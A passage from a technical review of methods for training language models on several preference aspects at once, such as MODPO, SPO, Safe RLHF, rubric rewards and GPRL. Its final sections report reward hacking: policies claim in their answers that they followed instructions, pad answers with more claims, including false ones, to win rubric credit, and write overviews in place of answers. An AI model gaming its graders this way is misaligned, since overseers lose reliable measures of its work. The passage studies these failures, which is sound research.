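| Coherence | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | 20.2% | Two of five |
| More detail and length | 22.6% | Only 0.9 for helpfulness |
| Brevity | 77.4% | None |

Developers can calculate the conflict rate before training, and here it was a good guide to how many models they need. They need a range of models for helpfulness and brevity, but probably only one for helpfulness and correctness. Each result comes from a single run.

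Tsoi and Dönmez also tried to avoid a new training run for every weight. On safety data, they either used the trained model with the closest weight or averaged the two models with the nearest weights. Both methods helped cover more trade-offs, but neither consistently matched a model trained at the target weight.

### One aspect at a time

Lou and colleagues' method, sequential preference optimization (SPO), needs no separate reward model. It first runs ordinary DPO on one aspect. A second round then trains on another aspect, with the first round's policy $\pi_1$ as the reference model and a constraint that the average reward on the first aspect must stay above a minimum. The best policy for this problem is

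$$\pi_2^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_1(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{\alpha R_1(x,y)+R_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where α is the importance of protecting the first aspect. The loss for the second round is

$$-\log\sigma\big(M_2-\alpha M_1\big)$$

where $M_2$ is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards in the current round, and $M_1$ is the same difference in the first round. SPO therefore has a margin term like MODPO's, but gets it from the earlier policy's implicit reward. As in ordinary DPO, developers can store the earlier models' log-probabilities.

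The loss replaces the constraint's minimum with α, so in practice SPO also produces a weighted sum. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(R_1/\beta)$, so the ideal result of both rounds maximises $(1+\alpha)R_1+R_2$. Suppose the first round trains on accuracy, where A leads by 2 points, and the second on brevity, where B leads by 3. The final policy should favour B by 1 point if α = 0, tie them if α = 0.5, and favour A by 1 point if α = 1.

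Setting α to zero gives plain sequential DPO, which in theory already counts both aspects equally. Real training can still damage what the model learned in the first round. Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 on helpfulness and harmlessness, and counted how often SPO gave the better answer on prompts from Anthropic's data:

| SPO's opponent | Helpfulness, 7B | Harmlessness, 7B | Helpfulness, 13B | Harmlessness, 13B |
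|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | 81.5% | 41.9% | 81.5% | 57.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 47.9% | 63.3% | 47.2% | 76.1% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 64.6% | 48.1% | 64.0% | 51.8% |
| Safe-RLHF (PPO with a reward model for each aspect) | 77.7% | 58.1% | 82.8% | 53.1% |

SPO nearly matched each specialised model on that model's own aspect and clearly beat it on the other. SPO was also much more helpful than sequential DPO at both model sizes. At 7 billion parameters, however, sequential DPO was safer, so SPO made a different trade-off there rather than improving on both aspects.

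### Scores for each sentence

A good answer can contain a bad sentence, which ordinary DPO reinforces along with the rest. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses GPT-4o to score every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. A weighted sum combines the five scores into one score $s$ per sentence.

Training matches the best sentences in the chosen answer with the worst in the rejected one. For a matched pair $k$, the loss is

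$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta s_{w,k}\sum_{t\in k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w_t)}-\beta s_{l,k}\sum_{t\in k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(l_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l_t)}\right)$$

where $w_t$ and $l_t$ are the tokens of the two sentences, each predicted from the text before it. The score acts as a separate β for each sentence. Because the aspects are already combined, 2D-DPO gives more detailed feedback but no control over the trade-off after training.

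2D-DPO's gains over DPO were small. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, DPO's win rate with Qwen2 7B was 29.4%. Scoring each sentence for helpfulness alone gave 29.8%, and scoring it on all five aspects gave 30.3%. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 25.9%, 26.7% and 27.0%. The confidence intervals extended about two points in each direction, so these differences could be chance. 2D-DPO also came first on two other chat benchmarks, but GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, and it is closely related to the model that wrote the labels and may share its preferences.

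### Telling the model which aspects won

MCDPO gives the model the reason for each label as part of its input. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, developed it for image generators. Each pair comes with a list of outcomes, such as a win on beauty and a loss on matching the prompt. The loss is the DPO loss for a policy that sees this list:

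$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,\gamma)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,\gamma)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ contains 1, 0 or −1 for a win, tie or loss on each aspect. A second term swaps the two images and flips every sign in $\gamma$. The model can therefore learn that the first image is more beautiful and the second fits the prompt better, without having to rank them overall. After training, a user can ask for wins on every aspect or only some.

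Beauty is easier to learn than matching the prompt, so it can dominate training. To prevent this, Jang and colleagues replaced random entries in $\gamma$ with ties. Without this step, the trained model's images beat the original model's on beauty 96% of the time, but their win rate for matching the prompt fell from 57.6% to 49.2%.

Their outcome lists combined human choices from Pick-a-Pic with results from four automatic scorers. The next table gives win rates against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 model. All methods used the same amount of data, and no training labels came from ImageReward or MPS.

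| Training | Beauty | Match with prompt | ImageReward | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62.6% | 60.4% | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| Average of DPO models trained on single aspects | 63.5% | 56.1% | 62.0% | 67.9% |
| DPO on pairs without conflicts | 84.1% | 62.8% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
| MCDPO | 91.8% | 57.6% | 82.9% | 76.7% |
| DPO on conflicting pairs only | 57.0% | 56.4% | 56.6% | 61.9% |
| MCDPO on conflicting pairs only | 83.2% | 56.0% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

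MCDPO learned much more from the conflicting pairs than DPO did. Its advantage over filtering them out is less certain. It was nearly eight points ahead of filtering on beauty, which its training labels measured directly, but only 3.7 points ahead on ImageReward and 0.1 on MPS, and it was behind on matching the prompt.

Some of MCDPO's lead over ordinary DPO also comes from features unrelated to training on several aspects. It adds new layers, and during generation it steers images towards the "win" condition and away from the "lose" condition. A version with these features but only human labels scored 75.9% on ImageReward and 73.2% on MPS, achieving more than half of MCDPO's improvement over DPO.

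### When one update helps one aspect and harms another

MODPO and loss weighting both define what training should optimise, but a method can also change how the model is updated. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, which starts with one DPO loss per aspect and searches for updates that reduce all of them.

A model with two parameters might have an accuracy loss with gradient $g_1=(1,0)$ and a brevity loss with gradient $g_2=(-2,1)$, weighted equally. The average gradient is $g_0=(-0.5,0.5)$. A small step against it increases the accuracy loss by 0.5 units for every 1.5 units by which it reduces the brevity loss, but a small step in the direction $(-1,-3)$ would reduce both losses equally.

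RACO corrects the average gradient to help the aspect that would otherwise improve least. A constant $c$ sets the length of the correction relative to the average gradient. In this example, the correction points along $g_1$. With $c=0.4$, the accuracy loss still rises, but less than half as fast as without the correction. With $c=0.8$, both losses fall. Chen and colleagues used these values for different models. RACO also caps each aspect's contribution to the correction at the weight the developer gave it, because otherwise the correction could favour an aspect the developer considers unimportant.

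RACO was tested on Reddit summaries labelled for quality and brevity, where the two labels picked opposite winners in 60% of pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on one aspect, loss weighting usually improved that aspect and harmed the other, while RACO improved both. This test measured how strongly the model preferred the winning summary in held-out pairs, so it doesn't show that the model's own summaries got better. In a second summarisation test, two scoring models rated summaries written by the trained models for their quality and faithfulness to the post, and RACO again achieved better trade-offs between the two aspects.

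On safety, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, RACO's win rates against loss weighting and another method ranged from 43% to 79%. The lower rates came mostly when harmlessness had more weight. In those cases, RACO was often slightly less safe but much more helpful, and the judge had instructions to put harmlessness first.

Chen and colleagues prove that wherever RACO converges, the weighted loss has a gradient of zero. RACO may therefore find a better such point than loss weighting does, or do less damage during training, but the theorem doesn't show that it can reach trade-offs that loss weighting couldn't reach in principle.

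### What a weighted sum can miss

Suppose three answers have these scores:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Total with equal weights | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Answer G | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer H | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

No answer beats G on both aspects, so G is on the Pareto front. But G never has the highest weighted total, because F's total is at least 5 when accuracy has a weight of at least 0.5, and H's is more than 5 otherwise. If the reference model gives all three answers the same probability and β is 1, the best policy for any weighted sum gives G a probability of at most 16%. Points on the front that maximise some weighted sum are called supported. G is not supported because it lies in a dent in the front between F and H.

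If the developer cares only about average scores, weighted sums are enough, because an unrestricted policy can fill any dent by mixing answers. For example, a model that gives F half the time and H half the time averages 5 on both aspects, which beats G. But a user who receives F gets a very long answer, and a user who receives H gets a very inaccurate one, so G is the best choice if every answer has to be reasonable on both aspects. A network that can't represent the right mixture can also have dents in its front.

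*MINT* (2026) selects preference pairs by the lowest-scoring aspect, so a high score on one aspect can't make up for a low score on another. This rule would choose G. It requires no weights, but the aspects have to be on comparable scales. Marking brevity out of 100 instead of 10 would make accuracy the lowest score almost every time.

With MOPO, the developer instead chooses one aspect to maximise and sets a minimum level for each of the others. Agnihotri (2025) presents the method in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a dissertation on reinforcement learning with constraints. According to *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), it recovered the true Pareto front on artificial problems and matched or beat competing methods on real data. The method still lacks a rigorous theoretical analysis.

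A limit can be easier to choose than a weight, because a developer may know how much brevity is enough without knowing how much accuracy to give up for it. But a limit on an average, like a weighted sum, can favour a policy that never gives a balanced answer. If average brevity must be at least 3, a policy can meet the limit by giving F three quarters of the time and H the rest. Its accuracy then averages 7, which is higher than that of the balanced answer, G.

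### Do the prompts cause the conflict?

Huang and colleagues argue that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness comes largely from the prompts. A request for bomb-making instructions has no answer that is both safe and very helpful. When a model answered prompts from a safety dataset, more than 30% of its answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 answers instead of 16 didn't improve the distribution.

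MORA uses a language model to combine such a prompt with a different request, so that an answer can refuse one part and help with the other. The policy then writes several answers to each new prompt. It is trained with the ordinary DPO loss, using the best safe answer as the chosen one and the worst unsafe answer as the rejected one.

They trained a version of Llama 3 on safety and helpfulness together, which also gives an outside test of the simpler methods:

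| Method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| DPO soups | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| MO-ODPO (online DPO with the weights in the prompt) | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MODPO beat soups and training on mixed data on both aspects, as it had in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. MORA did even better, but it used new prompts and new answers from the policy, while the other methods used existing data. Huang and colleagues therefore can't attribute the whole gain to combining two requests in one prompt.

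They also measured the two aspects on different prompts, using AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, for harmlessness and AlpacaEval for helpfulness. A model can do well on both by refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones, so no single answer has to trade one aspect for the other. Rewriting prompts is less likely to remove the conflict between accuracy and brevity, because a complicated question may need a long answer however the user phrases it.

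### Who chooses the weights?

The developer chooses the weights in MODPO, SPO and RACO. They can offer users several models with different weights, but users need to know what the weights mean. The effect of a 0.7 weight for accuracy depends on the scale of the scores. If the brevity scores doubled, weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity would have the same effect as weights of about 0.54 and 0.46 on the original scale.

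Another option is to write the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". One model can then serve every user, but the developer must decide which weights to train on. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) show in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that the best choice varies with the aspects. Of the three fixed sampling methods they tried, the one that concentrated on balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness.

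MAESTRO uses an adversary that keeps moving training towards the aspect weights that the model handles worst. It trains with PPO, not DPO, though the same idea could apply to online DPO. Training one model for all weights took 8.95 GPU-hours, compared with 101.94 for 11 separate reinforcement learning runs. MAESTRO's Pareto fronts were the best or close to the best in most of the paper's tests.

The adversary is used only to choose what the model trains on, and doesn't determine what users should get. If users can set the weights themselves, they can set the weight on harmlessness to zero. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, Lee and colleagues' model listed some at that setting, added advice about laws and licences when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness. The refusal seems excessive, but a user who wants dangerous instructions would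 set the harmlessness weight to zero.

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that the preferences of users or labellers shouldn't always override truthfulness, safety, privacy or the protection of third parties. The reasons that should count depend on the situation. This favours letting users change the weights only for matters such as length and style, and setting fixed limits on some other aspects, though no training method can decide where those limits should be.

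### How far can the scorers be trusted?

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on automatic evaluators, without human evaluation. This is a particular problem for methods that train on several aspects, because an error in one scorer can look like a trade-off between aspects.

Tsoi and Dönmez found such a case when they trained MODPO on UltraFeedback, pairing helpfulness with honesty, instruction following or truthfulness. Every model scored lower than the starting model on the second aspect, at every weight, although two measurements had suggested that MODPO could improve both aspects together. Each second aspect conflicted with helpfulness in fewer than 20% of pairs, and the starting model's answers that scored well on helpfulness usually scored well on the second aspect too.

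Many of the answers were long and repetitive. Some models averaged about 970 words, and more than 95% of their answers repeated a sequence of four tokens. Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with a setting that discouraged repetition. Average length roughly halved, and the scores for both aspects rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale where most scores fell between 0 and 1. The apparent conflict therefore came partly from how the models generated text. On HelpSteer, the same change hardly affected the scores.

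Using the same scorer for training and testing is even riskier, because the policy may have learned to exploit it. Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring existing answers on harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context, a competing method that had done well with the original scorers, did much worse.

New scorers are a useful check because they require no retraining. They can still share a bias with the old ones, such as a preference for long answers, if they were trained on similar comparisons. A ranking that holds under several different scorers is fairly good evidence about which method is better, but only human judges can show whether a model with a weight of 0.7 on accuracy gives people the trade-off they wanted.

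## Does a separate reward model handle several aspects better?

Separate reward models can use more detailed feedback than a single better-or-worse label, but much of the benefit comes from the feedback itself, and DPO can often use it too. A developer who trains on several aspects makes two choices that are easy to confuse. One is how to judge answers, with an overall verdict or with separate scores. The other is how to update the policy, with DPO or with reinforcement learning. All four combinations exist:

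| | DPO or a variant | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall verdict** | Ordinary DPO | Ordinary two-stage RLHF |
| **Separate judgements** | MODPO, DPO on checklist scores | Fine-grained RLHF, Safe RLHF, rubric rewards |

A comparison between ordinary DPO and Safe RLHF changes both choices at once, so it can't show which one helped.

With a separate scorer for each aspect, a developer can check each scorer against human labels, change how much each aspect counts without collecting new labels, score parts of an answer, or set a limit on one aspect.

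### Rewards for parts of an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a small model, T5-large, to answer questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked where each answer was irrelevant or repetitive, where it stated something false or unverifiable, and whether it left out information. The researchers then trained three reward models. One scores the relevance of each part of a sentence, another the accuracy of each sentence, and the third the completeness of the whole answer. PPO receives the reward

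$$r_t=\sum_k w_k R_k(t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $R_k(t)$ is reward model $k$'s score if token $t$ ends a passage that it judges, and zero otherwise.

The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness, and the relevance and accuracy models gave scores of +1 or −1. Suppose an answer has two short, relevant sentences, the second of which is false, and a completeness score of 0.5. The first sentence gets a reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, the second gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and completeness adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 at the end. An ordinary reward model would give the whole answer a single score, which would not show which sentence was false.

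For comparison, the same group of annotators ranked four answers to each question by overall quality. Both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question. The reward model trained on overall preferences ranked 57.2% of pairs correctly, while the completeness model ranked 70.9% of its own pairs correctly. Labels seem easier to learn when annotators judge something narrower than overall quality.

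Human judges then compared the resulting policies on 200 questions. The fine-grained policy made fewer factual and relevance errors than the one trained on overall preferences. Its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, judges preferred the fine-grained policy's answer in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. That difference, 61 wins to 49, could easily be chance, so the evidence for better overall quality is weaker than the evidence for fewer errors.

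Another experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how much locating a fault helps, even when quality has only one aspect. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using the same toxicity detector to score either the complete text or the change in toxicity after each sentence. The sentence scores add up to the score for the complete text, apart from a constant, so both versions favour the same outputs. But the average toxicity of the worst of four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence scores, and only to 0.130 with one score for the complete text. DPO can also use sentence scores, as 2D-DPO does, although 2D-DPO's gains were small.

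The three question-answering scorers also let the researchers change the trade-off without new labels, though each new set of weights required another PPO run. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers more relevant and about a third shorter, but the share of sentences that the accuracy model classified as correct fell from 86% to 76%. Removing the relevance model made answers about 76% longer than with all three scorers, because the policy copied large parts of the passages.

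### A limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators label each answer safe or unsafe and then rank pairs separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model learns the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns how harmful each answer is, and its training pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. PPO then looks for the most helpful policy whose average cost stays within a limit:

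$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. To enforce the limit, the algorithm maximises $R-\lambda C$. During training, it raises the penalty λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under.

Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and a cautious answer has a reward of 1.5 and a cost of −1. With λ = 2, the cautious answer scores 3.5 and the detailed answer scores 1. With λ = 0.2, the detailed answer scores 2.8 and the cautious answer scores 1.7.

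Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties improved one aspect at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable penalty when judged by GPT-4.

With an adjustable penalty, PPO still maximises a weighted sum at every step. If the policy can be any distribution, the best policy within the limit is also the best one for some fixed λ. The benefit is that training finds a suitable penalty and adapts it as the policy changes. The limit applies only to the average, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee.

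The most useful comparison in the Safe RLHF paper keeps PPO but changes the labels. Annotators compared answers from the first round of training and gave a single overall preference. They agreed 61.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% when judging helpfulness alone and 66.5% when judging safety alone. PPO trained on the overall preferences made the model clearly more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

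Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. The team collected new labels in every round and, from the second round on, added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

Developers can also train a model towards a safety limit without PPO. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) builds on Safe RLHF's formulation, and SafeDPO uses supervised learning for the same kind of constrained problem. Lou and colleagues' SPO beat Safe RLHF in most comparisons.

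### From a list of criteria to a reward

Helpfulness and harmlessness apply to almost any prompt. A rubric instead lists criteria for one particular prompt, like an examiner's marking scheme. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using reference answers as a guide. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

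$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise.

One of the questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours of treatment. Its rubric has two essential criteria with a weight of 1.0 each, one of which is the correct dose. Three important criteria have weights of 0.7 each, an optional one has 0.3, and a mistake to avoid has 0.9, for a total of 5.3. An answer that gets only the dose wrong scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. The weighted sum gives the same score to an answer that has the right dose but omits the patient's data and the optional explanation of a test result, although the wrong dose is much more dangerous.

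*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem by separating hard rules from principles. Its scorer, ReVeR, counts the hard rules an answer meets, then adds a fraction below one for how well it follows the principles. An answer that meets three hard rules but gets no marks for the principles scores 3, while one that meets two and gets full marks scores 2.99. ReVeR also runs short programs to check things that language models often get wrong, such as word counts. But all hard rules count equally, so if the correct dose and the word limit were both hard rules, a wrong dose would lower the score no more than a missed word limit.

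Yes-or-no criteria can also produce many ties. With five equally weighted criteria, an answer can get only six possible scores. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". A judge that is 95% sure of "true" then gives 0.9, and one that is 60% sure gives 0.2, although both would have answered yes.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the whole rubric to the judge and asking for a single mark out of ten. This worked better than the fixed weighted sum, but it hides how the judge combined the criteria. They used the mark as the reward for GRPO and tested Qwen2.5-7B on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors:

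| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

All five versions used GRPO, so the differences come from how their answers were judged. Both the rubrics and the information in the reference answers helped. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained with rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the rubric-trained model beat the one trained on plain marks by up to a relative 7%.

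### Checklists with DPO

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses similar criteria but trains with DPO. For each instruction, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model writes a checklist with a weight for each item. The policy writes two answers, and the Qwen model scores each of them from 0 to 100 on every item. For items that code can check exactly, a program's result also counts towards the score. The method keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest score difference on any single item. In each pair, the answer with the higher weighted average score becomes the chosen one.

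The paper also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs chosen by other judges. This comparison keeps the update the same and varies only the judging:

| Source of DPO's labels | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Average of four fixed aspects | 69.1 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
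| Overall mark from the 72B model | 68.9 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklists gave the best results on the two tests of instruction following, IFEval and InFoBench. Skywork, an ordinary reward model with a single score, did better on the two general chat tests, especially AlpacaEval. The title's claim holds for following instructions but not for chat in general. Checklist scores were also a poor guide to safety, picking the better answer in 71.4% of safety pairs on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 93.0% for Skywork.

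The large model's results with and without a checklist are the clearest evidence for detailed judging. The same model judged the answers and DPO trained the policy in both cases, but the checklist gave better results on all four tests.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) found a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. With iterative DPO and fresh answers, selecting pairs by rubric raised the average score from 81.14 to 82.69, while selecting them by outcome lowered it to 75.82.

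### Is one score the wrong form?

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single score is the wrong kind of reward for open-ended quality. Reinforcement learning improves whichever aspect the score is most sensitive to, they say, and can neglect the others. Their method, GPRL, uses a preference model that compares answers along $k$ dimensions. In each dimension, an answer has two coordinates, $(a_i,b_i)$, and its lead over another answer is

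$$s(y_i,y_j)=b_i\,a_j-a_i\,b_j$$

Unlike a single score, this formula can represent circular preferences. For example, in a single dimension, three answers can have coordinates on a circle of radius 1, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°. The second answer then beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each by 0.87.

GPRL generates eight answers to each prompt and, for each dimension, calculates each answer's average lead over the others. It then rescales the leads so that every dimension has the same spread, which stops a dimension with large values from dominating the total. It adds the rescaled leads using weights that depend on the prompt, and uses the total as the advantage in GRPO.

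The policy update therefore still receives one number per answer. In the circular example, each of the three answers has one win and one loss of the same size, so its average lead is zero and GPRL learns nothing from it.

Umer and colleagues also prove that GPRL can reject a policy that improves one dimension and damages the rest, while a single score would reward it. But the proof assumes that the single score ranks the damaging policy higher, and a single score with better weights could reject it too.

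GPRL performed well in practice. The paper started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained two kinds of 8-billion-parameter preference model on the same comparisons. One was an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and the other had three dimensions:

| Method | Preference model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 40.3% | 7.90 |
| GPO, an iterative method | Bradley–Terry | 40.4% | 7.87 |
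| GPO | Three dimensions | 39.0% | 8.03 |
| GRPO | Bradley–Terry | 41.9% | 7.69 |
| GPRL | Three dimensions | 56.5% | 8.33 |

The three-dimensional model gave GPO no consistent advantage, because GPO adds the dimensions together before it compares an answer with the others. GPRL scored 44.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with one dimension, so most of its lead depends on having several. Rescaling each dimension separately added about 4 points, and a monitor that reduces the weight of any dimension whose influence grows too much added another 3.7. Whether detailed judgements help can therefore depend on how the policy is updated.

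The evidence comes from one starting model, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on AlpacaEval 2. DPO also trained without fresh answers, so its low score doesn't isolate the effect of using several dimensions. The preference model learned its dimensions from ordinary better-or-worse labels, and the researchers later interpreted those dimensions as contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity. A developer who needs a dimension for safety can't rely on this process to produce one.

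### The same judgements with different updates

Few experiments keep the aspect labels the same and change only the training method, and their results don't consistently favour reinforcement learning. MODPO matched or beat multi-objective RLHF, but PPO produced much more helpful models than DPO in Xu and colleagues' safety experiments.

Rubric scorers make it easier to compare DPO with GRPO because the same scorer can serve both. Jiang and colleagues use one scorer's ratings to pick the best and worst of several answers as a preference pair for DPO, and use the scores directly as rewards for GRPO. DPO then learns only from the order of the two answers, while GRPO also uses the sizes of the score differences within a group.

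Liu and Wang trained policies with both methods and found that a more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better policy. Under GRPO, the most accurate rival pairwise judge led to a policy whose answers included claims that they followed the instructions. That policy scored lower on IFEval than the model it started from.

### Exploiting the scorers

A policy can exploit a judge by, for example, claiming to have followed the instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how common such exploitation is. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models then checked whether the policy had met the criteria that its judge newly marked as satisfied.

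With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all three models rejected 39% of this new credit early in medical training and 65% by the end. Often the judge had given credit for meeting only one of a criterion's two requirements. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, they rejected 15% to 21%, with no upward trend. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, so some of its measured gains may come from similar errors.

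A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare the original model to the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubrics, the three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without them they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

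The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could be false or irrelevant. The policy therefore learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't retrain the policy with more criteria against errors.

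DPO doesn't remove this risk. In early checklist experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The developers added a requirement to every checklist that the response be direct and contain no irrelevant material.

Other projects try to make exploitation harder, or to make it easier to detect. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria during each training step, so the policy can't rely on the same ones every time. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a judge known biases so they can see when a policy starts to exploit them.

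Detailed judging can also take far longer than updating the policy. In the checklist experiments, DPO training took about 3 hours on eight H100 GPUs, but grading the answers took 92 hours on the same hardware because the judge scored every item 25 times. Scoring each item five times cut the grading to 40 hours, with similar results on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistent gains on FollowBench, a test with harder combinations of instructions. Wu and colleagues used three small scorers, which added only about 1% to training time.
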